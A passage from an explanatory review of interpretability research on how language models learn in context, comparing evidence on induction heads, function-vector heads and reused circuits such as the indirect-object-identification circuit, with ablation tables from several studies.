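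These heads seem to follow a looser version of the same rule, in which they find something similar to the current text and use what came after it. This is plausible because an induction head compares vectors from the residual stream. If earlier layers give "January bird" and "April fish" similar vectors, the same comparison can match them. But Olsson and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis. They describe the examples as anecdotal, and they did not remove the heads to see whether the model could still do the tasks.

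The way induction heads work is also a good reason to believe that they contribute to in-context learning. They look for earlier matches, so they have more text to search as the context grows and should help more with later tokens. This doesn't establish how large their contribution is. Olsson and colleagues see no serious alternative explanation for in-context learning in two-layer attention-only models. The main other candidate is simpler copying heads, but one-layer models have those too and show little in-context learning.

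### From small models to large ones

The last of the six arguments is that large models look much like small ones. Every model with more than one layer went through the same abrupt change, formed induction heads and ended with a token-loss difference of about 0.4. If large models relied on a different mechanism, Olsson and colleagues would expect to see some sign of it in these measurements.

However, the token-loss difference may not be sensitive enough to show one. It was about the same in a two-layer model as in a model with 13 billion parameters, even though the large model predicted every token better. Most of the large model's advantage appeared within the first ten tokens, and this measure starts at the 50th. Larger models also have more heads, which could form other mechanisms during the same abrupt change. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative to their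 hypothesis.

A model's design can also affect how much it relies on induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares standard models with ones that gain layers during training and ones that reuse the same layers. Removing many induction heads reduced both the token-loss measure and few-shot performance more in the other two designs than in the standard one. The damage was greater for later tokens, as expected if induction heads help a model use a long context.

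### Few-shot tasks in Llama 3 and InternLM2

Later researchers ran the ablations that were missing for larger models, usually measuring few-shot accuracy instead of the token-loss difference. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) studied Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 20B. They used mean ablation to remove the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest induction scores, about 10 or 31 of Llama's 1,024 heads. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

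The tasks used meaningless labels, so the models had to learn the rule from the prompt. In one task, "Foo" labeled two alternating letters, as in "Q A Q A", and "Bar" labeled a random sequence. In another, "Foo" labeled a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" labeled a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The table shows accuracy in percent. Each prompt contained 20 examples in the tasks with four labels and 10 in the others.

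| Model and task | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, alternating letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, one letter then another repeated | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Llama, mirrored letters | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Llama, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
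| Llama, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2, alternating letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Removing about 10 induction heads lowered Llama's accuracy on alternating letters by 31.6 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for random heads. With 3% of its heads removed, Llama was close to guessing on all three letter tasks. This is much better evidence about few-shot learning than the original study provided, because it is causal, comes from larger models, and includes a control for the layers involved.

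Crosbie and Shutova also tested whether the heads' attention pattern was responsible. They left the heads in place but stopped each token from attending to anything that had directly followed a similar token. For example, the colon before the missing label could no longer attend to the earlier labels. In Llama, blocking this pattern in 3% of the heads lowered accuracy on alternating letters to 58.7%, not far from the 51.5% with the heads removed. In InternLM2, accuracy fell to 61.2%, lower than with the heads removed. The blocked heads may have attended to other positions instead and added misleading information.

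The experiment doesn't show that these heads detect the rule on their own. The last colon matches every earlier colon, so simple induction would give equal attention to the "Foo" and "Bar" labels. A head can favour the right label only if it has information about whether the current letters alternate, and other parts of the model presumably supply at least some of that information.

The results for ordinary language tasks are less uniform. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much accuracy rose when they added ten examples to the prompt, and what share of that gain disappeared when they removed attention heads. In Llama, removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores eliminated 63.8% of the gain in classifying sentences as subjective or objective, compared with 11.8% for random heads. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, it eliminated 113% of the gain, so the examples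 now slightly lowered accuracy.

But for detecting hate speech, removing 1% of induction heads in Llama did not hurt performance considerably more than removing random heads. Some tasks gave no evidence either way because the examples had not helped the intact model. Crosbie and Shutova also note that their experiments can't rule out other mechanisms. They chose the heads by induction score alone, and some may have mattered for another reason, such as encoding the task, as function-vector heads do.

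### Structured sequences, ordered recall and speech

Simple induction can't predict some repeating patterns. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built sequences from blocks of the same tokens in different orders, such as "A B C", "B C A" and "C B A". After C, the next token is A in the second block but B in the third. A head that attends equally to every token that has followed C can't predict which one comes next. In harder sequences, the blocks formed larger repeating patterns.

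Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters all learned to predict these sequences from the context. Some induction heads in later layers gradually came to attend to the right continuation, while those in earlier layers did not. When Saanum and colleagues removed all the induction heads, the two smaller models' accuracy fell to chance, and the largest model's dropped sharply but stayed above chance. Removing an equal number of other heads had little effect.

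The induction heads relied on other heads to identify the block. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Saanum and colleagues removed a head that attended to the previous token. An induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but that induction head almost completely lost its ability to pick those from the right kind of block. So induction heads can support more than literal copying, but only as part of a larger circuit.

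In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) studied whether induction heads help models recall items in order. Each prompt contained ten lists of 14 letters. An exact copy followed each of the first nine lists, and the model had to copy the tenth. The researchers measured the probability that the model followed a recalled letter with the correct next one. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, this probability was 0.98 with no heads removed. It fell to 0.28 when they removed the 50 heads with the highest induction scores, but only to 0.90 when they removed 50 random heads.

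The pattern did not hold for every model and ablation size. In the base version of Llama, removing 25 random heads reduced the probability to 0.46, slightly lower than the 0.54 left after removing 25 induction heads. In the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5 7B, removing 50 induction heads reduced the probability to 0 and removing 50 random heads left it at 1.00, but removing 100 random heads also reduced it to 0. Removing that many heads seems to damage the model regardless of what the heads do. Mistral and Gemma models did not learn the task reliably enough to test.

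Bajaj and colleagues also ran a simpler test, with 500 random words followed by a repeat of one from the middle. The base version of Gemma 2 9B assigned a 7.1% probability to the word that had originally followed the repeated one. Removing 100 induction heads lowered this to 0.2%, and removing 100 random heads lowered it to 0.5%. In most of the other models, removing random heads increased the probability, and Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of those heads normally work against induction. Even with no heads removed, Llama showed almost no preference for the word that had come next, so a model with induction heads won't necessarily continue a sequence after a single repeated word.

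Induction heads may also matter beyond text. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) studied SpiritLM, a version of Llama 2 7B trained further on a mixture of text and speech. The prompt paired written sentences with recordings of them, and the model had to speak a new sentence. Removing the 50 heads that most strongly showed the induction attention pattern on speech tokens greatly reduced accuracy, while removing 50 random heads had a small effect.

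Half of those 50 heads were also among the top 50 for text. Removing only the 25 speech-specific heads did about as much damage as removing all 50, while removing the 25 text-specific heads did less. However, Pouw and colleagues measured the effect only on prompts with examples, so it is unclear how much of the damage was to learning from the examples and how much was to producing speech at all.

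These tasks all involve repeating or matching something in the prompt, which induction heads should be good at. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) compares answers that a model can copy from its prompt with answers it has to assemble from separate parts. Silencing the 16 heads with the highest induction scores in Pythia lowered accuracy on combinations shown in the prompt, from 0.66 to 0.26 in one comparison and from 0.81 to 0.56 in another. Accuracy on new combinations rose slightly, from 0.03 to 0.07 and from 0.05 to 0.11. But Pythia could hardly solve new combinations even with those heads active, so induction heads might still matter in a model that can solve them.

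## Does few-shot learning depend on induction heads or on other heads?

Given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", a model should answer "dirty". That word isn't in the prompt, so a head that only copies tokens can't supply it. Some of the heads that Crosbie and Shutova removed may have mattered because they were also function-vector heads, which are attention heads whose output compactly encodes the task shown in the prompt's examples.

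### Extracting a function vector

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) began by averaging GPT-J's residual-stream vector at the last token of many antonym prompts. They then added this average to a prompt that contained a new word but no examples, and the model gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time.

To find out which attention heads supply this information, they used a form of activation patching:

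1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples of a task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, as in "hot: small, big: cold", so that the prompt no longer shows the task.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1.

The head's score is

score = P(right answer with the replacement) − P(right answer without it)

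If the probability of "dirty" rises from 0.10 to 0.16, the head's score on that prompt is 0.06. Todd and colleagues averaged the scores over many prompts and tasks, and kept the 10 highest-scoring of GPT-J's 448 heads. They used the same 10 heads for every task, and summed the heads' average outputs on a task to get the function vector for that task.

They then added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, in percent:

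| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten correct examples, so they measure how much of its existing ability the vector restores. On 34 other tasks, with no examples in the prompt, GPT-J reached 46.1% accuracy with the vector and Llama 2 70B reached 74.2%.

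The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally completed "The word 'daily' means" with "every day", but with the English-to-French vector it wrote "tous les jours".

A function vector does more than promote a list of likely answers, according to a test by Todd and colleagues. When they converted the vector for capitals into a ranking of tokens, the top ones included "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". They built new vectors that promoted the same top 100 tokens as the originals. For capitals, the model was right 58.1% of the time with the new vector, compared with 83.2% with the original. For antonyms, it was right only 4.8% of the time, compared with 48.2%. The original vectors also had little effect in late layers, which suggests that the model needs its later layers to carry out the task.

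Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, independently found a similar effect. They gave a model examples such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by an unrelated query, "Plum →", and saved the whole residual-stream vector at the last arrow after a middle layer. They then replaced the vector at the arrow in "Corn →" with the saved one. Across 18 tasks, models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters kept about 80–90% of their normal few-shot accuracy. Without examples or the vector, they reached only 10–20%.

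In another test, Hendel and colleagues left examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector for a different task. In three such pairings, accuracy on the inserted task was between 77% and 95%, so the model relied mainly on the vector even when the prompt contained conflicting examples. But inserting the vector replaces everything in the residual stream at that position, so this method can't identify which heads wrote the task information.

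### How far a function vector carries over

A model's representation of "antonym" should ideally be the same however the prompt presents the task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared function vectors from open-ended English prompts, open-ended prompts in another language, and multiple-choice prompts. In four Llama and Qwen models, open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same relation produced vectors that pointed in nearly unrelated directions.

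This difference affected the models' answers. In one test, the prompt mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French, and the last word was "salty". In Llama 3.1 70B, an antonym vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector from French prompts made the beginnings of French words more likely instead. A vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because answers in those prompts began with one.

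Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, regardless of format. A vector built from these heads promoted "sweet" in all three cases, by 35 to 54 points. The top five heads of this kind did not overlap with the top five function-vector heads in any model. But the format-independent vectors had smaller effects when the formats matched, and almost none on prompts without examples. The heads with the strongest influence on few-shot answers therefore seem to encode how to answer as well as which relation to apply.

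The method may not work in every model either. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors have not yet made Gemma 3 models perform a task without examples.

### Ablation with exclusion

Adding a function vector shows that it can trigger a task, but not that the model depends on function-vector heads when the prompt contains examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt tested this by removing function-vector heads and induction heads from the same 12 models. They used seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

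They gave every head an induction score, measured on repeated random tokens, and a function-vector score, measured with Todd and colleagues' method. They then compared the top 2% of heads on each score. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. The absence of overlap means less in the smaller models, where 2% is only a few heads. Pythia 70M has 48 heads, so each group contains one.

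Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct, but their scores are related. In most of the models, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, and induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector scores. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores can therefore remove some function-vector heads too, especially if researchers remove many heads.

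Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this problem by using ablation with exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for function vectors and took the next one on the list. When they removed function-vector heads, they skipped the top 2% for induction. This invented example shows which three induction heads they would remove:

| Head | Rank by induction score | Top function-vector head? | Removed without exclusion? | Removed with exclusion? |
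|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| B | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | 4 | No | No | Yes |

They removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by mean ablation and tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. They had not used any of these tasks to compute the function-vector scores.

Without exclusion, removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found, but removing function-vector heads reduced it even more. With exclusion, which left the top function-vector heads in place, most of the effect of removing induction heads disappeared. In models with more than a billion parameters, the remaining effect was about the same as that of removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop in accuracy when the top induction heads were left in place. The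 gap between the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in Pythia 70M their effects were similar.

This is strong evidence that large models can do these tasks without most of their induction heads. The comparison between the two kinds of head, however, favors function-vector heads, because their score is close to what the ablation measures. A head gets a high function-vector score by raising the probability of the right answer on few-shot prompts. The induction score instead measures whether a head attends to certain positions in random text, regardless of whether this affects any answer. Using different tasks for scoring and testing reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

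Excluding heads with both properties from an ablation also doesn't show how those heads contribute. Sparing head B in the example keeps both its induction behaviour and its function-vector output. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the earlier effect of removing induction heads to the function-vector behaviour of heads like B. That is plausible, since removing function-vector heads with low induction scores also harms few-shot learning, but ablating a whole head can't separate its two roles.

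### The opposite result for token-loss difference

The pattern is different for the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this drop more than removing function-vector heads did, again with exclusion. This gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads.

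A later experiment shows why this result is easy to misread. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl and colleagues repeated the ablations with exclusion in three models of about 3 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss by a roughly constant amount after the early tokens, while the increase from removing induction heads grew with position. In the standard model, removing function-vector heads raised the loss more, even for late tokens, but removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more.

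Both findings can be true because the measure subtracts one loss from another. These invented figures show how:

| Heads removed | Loss at the 50th token | Loss at the 500th token | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Function-vector heads | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Induction heads | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

Here, removing the function-vector heads harms predictions more at both positions, but the token-loss difference doesn't change. The measure identifies components that become more useful as the context grows, which may not be the most useful overall.

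Yin and Steinhardt attribute the difference between their conclusion and Olsson and colleagues' mainly to the choice of measure. They also cite the overlap between the two kinds of head and the small size of the models in which earlier researchers had studied the mechanism in detail.

This explains Olsson and colleagues' results better than Crosbie and Shutova's, which also concern few-shot accuracy. Crosbie and Shutova did not use exclusion, so function-vector heads could account for some of the harm they measured. Their experiment that blocked the heads' attention doesn't rule this out, because the blocked positions included the answers in the examples, and Todd and colleagues found that function-vector heads attend mainly to those answers.

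But Crosbie and Shutova found the clearest effects on letter patterns with meaningless labels, while Yin and Steinhardt mostly tested tasks such as translation, antonyms and choosing an item from a list. Induction heads may matter more when a task depends on comparing sequences in the prompt. An ablation with exclusion on the letter patterns would help settle this.

### Induction heads that become function-vector heads

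The two kinds of head also appear at different times in training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight snapshots of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply before levelling off. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training.

Many of the final function-vector heads had started out with high induction scores, which later fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest two possible explanations:

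- Induction is a simpler, early version of the function-vector mechanism, and gives way to it once the model has learned something more effective.
- These heads combine induction with other functions. Their induction scores fall because their attention has to serve several purposes, not because they stop doing induction.

Removing function-vector heads with low induction scores does a lot of harm. This counts against the second explanation, because those heads should matter less if function-vector heads depended on combining induction with something else. The first explanation doesn't account for why some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

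Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads appeared. This suggests that induction heads contribute to few-shot learning early in training, even if larger models hardly need them for these tasks later.

### Training a model to do more induction

If induction heads were the bottleneck for few-shot learning, encouraging them should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this by training models with about 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. Some models were trained only on ordinary text, while others were also trained on snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. The chance of a snippet appearing before each text was 50% at the start of training and fell steadily to zero. Training used the same amount of computation for all models of the same size.

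In the two smaller models, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers and slightly increased their number. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on ordinary text had the stronger early peaks. Few-shot results on standard benchmarks hardly differed between the training methods. On 19 tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, the largest model did best when it was trained only on ordinary text.

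Sabry and Belz then removed the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores, and compared the effect with removing random heads. The table shows the relative change in the average score on Todd and colleagues' tasks, in percent:

| Model size | Ordinary text: induction heads removed | Ordinary text: random heads removed | With snippets: induction heads removed | With snippets: random heads removed |
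|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | −22.6 | +17.0 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
| 500 million | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| 1 billion | −19.5 | −4.0 | −14.5 | −2.6 |

The models trained on ordinary text lost more performance when their induction heads were removed. Sabry and Belz conclude that training can make a mechanism more visible without making the model depend on it more. They suggest that the snippets led the models trained on them to form several induction heads that could substitute for one another.

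The table shows that removing induction heads did much more harm than removing random ones, but this does not necessarily contradict Yin and Steinhardt. Sabry and Belz describe no step to spare function-vector heads, and their models were no larger than the size at which Yin and Steinhardt's effect became clear. Choosing heads layer by layer also brings in heads that do little induction. The smallest model has 12 heads in each layer, so 2% is less than one head, but the researchers' measurements used at least one per layer. Only 3 of the heads chosen this way in the ordinary model had a positive induction score. If the ablation used the same selection, most of the heads it removed were not induction heads.

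The snippets also replaced some ordinary text, which could have cancelled out a benefit from better induction. At 1 billion parameters, they increased perplexity on ordinary text from 14.1 to 14.9.

### Grown and looped models

A change in architecture increased the models' reliance on induction heads. Kapl and colleagues compared three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The standard model had 36 layers. The grown model started with four layers and gained four more at a time by copying existing ones. The looped model ran the same block of eight layers twice.

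Growing the model copied its induction heads along with its layers. Of the 12 strongest induction heads in the finished model, 10 descended from two heads that already had high induction scores when the model had four layers. The copies trained separately after each split, so they could have lost this behaviour, but these 10 kept it.

Kapl and colleagues measured this greater reliance on induction heads by removing them while leaving the top function-vector heads intact, so induction heads can contribute to few-shot learning in their own right. In all three models, though, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. This replicates Yin and Steinhardt's main finding in models with a different training history.

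The grown model also gained more from worked examples. With eight examples, it scored about 7 percentage points higher than the standard model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This contrasts with Sabry and Belz's results, in which more induction activity brought no consistent benefit. But growth changes much else in a model, so the improvement may not come from the induction heads.

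### Copying tokens and copying meanings

The standard induction score uses random tokens, so it favours token induction heads over concept induction heads, which copy a word's meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht and colleagues found that the two kinds attend to different tokens. When a model is about to repeat "windowpane", which its tokenizer splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token induction heads attend to "window". Concept induction heads attend to "ane", because models tend to gather a word's meaning at its last token.

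Feucht and colleagues removed each kind of head from four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama 2 7B, the results were:

| Task | Token induction heads removed | Concept induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Fails | Little effect |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Little effect | Accuracy falls |

The models therefore seem to have two routes for copying, and either is enough for ordinary English words. Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B gave similar results, but the effects of removing token induction heads were less clear in Pythia 6.9B. When the researchers removed 32 token induction heads from Llama 2 7B and asked it to repeat a passage, it paraphrased instead, for example by changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Llama 3 8B rewrote a loop in a computer program as a shorter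 expression.

Yin and Steinhardt's induction score would mostly have picked out token induction heads, so they showed that large models can do few-shot tasks without exact copying, but not that the models can do them without any form of induction.

Concept induction heads and function-vector heads are related too. In both Llama models, the same head ranked first on both scores. Since Feucht and colleagues ranked heads by copying score alone, some of the damage to translation may have come from losing function-vector heads. But a patching experiment suggests that the two groups have different roles:

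- Patching concept induction heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one changed the word but not the language. If the Spanish word meant "child", the model gave the Chinese word for "child".
- Patching function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one changed the language but not the word. The model translated the German word into English.

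In translation, concept induction heads apparently supply the word's meaning, while function-vector heads supply the operation to perform on it. Because translation needs both, ablating either group would make that group look solely responsible.

### Are function vectors a product of induction?

Function-vector heads may perform a more abstract kind of induction themselves. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied patterns of arbitrary words. If the examples are "cat, map, cat" and "sun, box, sun", the model should complete "tree, pen" with "tree". They describe a circuit with three stages:

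1. Symbolic abstraction heads convert the words into variables, so that each example becomes "A, B, A".
2. Symbolic induction heads continue the sequence of variables, predicting A after "A, B".
3. Retrieval heads find the word that A stands for in the current line.

The symbolic induction heads resemble function-vector heads. They are in the middle layers and attend mainly to the last item of each example, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the heads' output can serve as a function vector.

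Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested this connection in Gemma 2 2B. Wessel extracted a function vector for each of two rules, repeating the first word or repeating the second. The table shows accuracy on prompts with no examples, in percent:

| Condition | Repeat the first word | Repeat the second word |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1 | 11 |
| Function vector added | 86 | 89 |
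| Vector added, symbolic induction heads removed | 65 | 89 |
| Vector added, retrieval heads removed | 13 | 29 |

The vector fully replaced the symbolic induction heads for one rule and partly replaced them for the other. It helped little without the nine retrieval heads, which still had to fetch the right word. Wessel multiplied the vector by 25 before adding it, but random vectors of the same size reduced accuracy to 0.5%, so the size of the change doesn't explain the result. The task is simple, and copying one of two words always solves it. Still, the experiment shows how a function vector can specify a task that other heads then carry out.

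Some heads that encode a task do not get high function-vector scores. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines a task in which the answer to every example sum is one too high, such as "2 + 2 = 5". Six heads together supply the instruction to add one. Todd and colleagues' method for selecting function-vector heads picks none of these six, so removing only the heads with high scores may leave some task information in place.

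Removing a whole group of heads can also hide what its members do. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) tested heads that responded to the example labels in three Pythia models. Some, which Wang calls writers, supported the right answer, while others, called cancellers, opposed it. In Pythia 410M, removing the writers lowered the log-odds of the right answer by 0.25 on one task, and removing the cancellers raised them by 0.29. Removing both groups together had almost no effect.

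Removing only the cancellers increased accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across the three models and two tasks. The models were weak at these tasks to begin with (Pythia 410M was right 54.6% of the time on a task with two possible answers), so the same opposition may not occur when a model has mastered a task. But the result is a reason for caution about any group ablation that has no effect, including the removal of induction heads from large models, because the heads may do nothing for the task or some may help while others hurt performance.

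## Are the same components used for different tasks and found in different models?

A module should be reused across tasks and recur across models. To test for reuse, researchers map the circuit for one task and check whether the same heads or neurons appear in the circuit for another. They often start with indirect object identification, the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary".

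### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small does this task. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates. A simple method that always works is to list the names, discard any that appear twice and give the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads, out of 144, that together carry out something like this method. The main steps are:

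1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has already appeared.
2. At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") pick up this signal and make later heads attend less to "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the names and copy what they attend to. With "John" suppressed, they attend mostly to "Mary".

The circuit also contains negative name-mover heads, which make the right answer less likely, and backup heads that take over if the name movers are ablated.

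The circuit also includes two induction heads. At the second "John", they attend to "and", the word that followed the first "John". The S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output to tell where the first "John" was. This role is unexpected, because continuing the pattern would make the model predict "and", which would not help here.

Wang and colleagues tested this by patching the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different position signal did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions did less than 8% as much. Both induction heads also passed the standard test on repeated random tokens, so GPT-2 small uses heads that can copy for a task in which their copying doesn't help. This is good evidence of reuse, but it also shows that the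 label "induction head" doesn't fully describe what these heads contribute. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the heads encode the position.

With all the other heads mean-ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. But Wang and colleagues also searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The largest difference they found was 87% of the original preference, so the circuit leaves out other ways the model can do the task.

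### The same heads on a second task

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared the circuit for indirect object identification with the one for a task called Colored Objects. The prompt gives one worked example, then might describe a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask what colour the pencil is. GPT-2 small does this badly, so they used GPT-2 medium, after confirming that its circuit for indirect object identification is similar to the one in GPT-2 small.

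The Colored Objects circuit also starts by detecting a repetition, this time of "pencil", and ends with mover heads that copy a word from the prompt. The two circuits have 32 heads in total and share 25 of them (78%). The other seven account for the main difference between the tasks: three inhibition heads and a negative mover head indicate what not to copy in the names task, while three content-gatherer heads in the colours task bring information about the question to the last position and indicate what to copy.

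Two circuits in the same model can overlap much less than this. Merullo and colleagues give the example of the greater-than task, in which a model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for that task shares almost no heads with the circuit for names.

GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours in the question, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they attended to all the colours and so gave no useful signal. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to divide their attention between the two wrong colours.

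| Heads adjusted | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The higher accuracy is not very surprising, because the researchers had to know the wrong answers to direct the heads towards them. A head that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to will improve accuracy when directed at the wrong colours. The mover heads provide better evidence, since the researchers had not changed them. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Inhibition heads affect mover heads in the same way when the model chooses between names, so this connection works for both tasks, even though GPT-2 medium doesn't use it well for colours.

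### Circuits for editing strings

Merullo and colleagues compared two tasks in a model trained on ordinary text. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a small transformer (58 million parameters) on ten string-editing operations, which made it easier to say how the tasks should be related. Unlike GPT-2, the model had separate parts for reading the input and writing the output.

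For each operation, they searched for the smallest set of values in the layers' outputs that could reproduce the model's answers when they fixed every other value at its average. The circuits kept between 13% and 39% of the values. The table shows how accurately the circuits for six operations performed all six, in percent:

| Circuit | Should turn "A B C D" into | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse | Swap | Shift |
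|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D | 99 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 16 | 1 |
| Echo | A B C D D | 83 | 93 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D | 90 | 6 | 86 | 12 | 21 | 1 |
| Reverse | D C B A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 1 | 0 |
| Swap | D B C A | 65 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 94 | 7 |
| Shift | B C D A | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95 |

The circuits for echo, repeat and swap can all copy, but the copy circuit can't do any of those operations reliably. This makes sense if copying is part of the other three. However, the repeat circuit contains only 42% of the copy circuit's values and still copies correctly 90% of the time. The model can apparently copy with more than one set of units, so these circuits share the ability to copy more consistently than they share particular units.

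Overlap between circuits was a poor guide to what they could do. Mondorf and colleagues measured it by dividing the number of values two circuits shared by the number in at least one of them. Reverse and swap had the highest overlap in the table, 0.42, whereas two random circuits of the same sizes would overlap by about 0.09. Yet the reverse circuit almost never swapped correctly. Repeat and copy had an overlap of only 0.27.

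Combining circuits sometimes produced a new ability. The repeat circuit echoed a string correctly 6% of the time and the reverse circuit never did, but a circuit with the values of both succeeded 78% of the time. Combining swap and reverse raised accuracy on shift to 33%, from 7% and 0% for the separate circuits. The combined circuits were worse at their original operations. For instance, combining reverse with repeat lowered accuracy on reverse from 96% to 10%.

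The result suggests that the circuits share useful parts, but not that the model builds new operations out of old ones. Applying repeat and then reverse would turn "A B C D" into "D C B A D C B A", which has little to do with echo. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the second circuit's values moves the model's activations towards those of another task it has already learned. A larger circuit may also gain abilities because it leaves out less of the full model, which can do all these operations.

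### Components that every task needs

Two tasks may share a component because the model uses the same method for both, or because it needs that component for almost everything it does. Removing a car's fuel pump would stop it from parking and overtaking, but the two manoeuvres have little else in common.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this using six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and school science questions, in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each example, they selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consisted of the units that they had selected in at least half of its examples. They then set the circuits to zero, one at a time, and calculated

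specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

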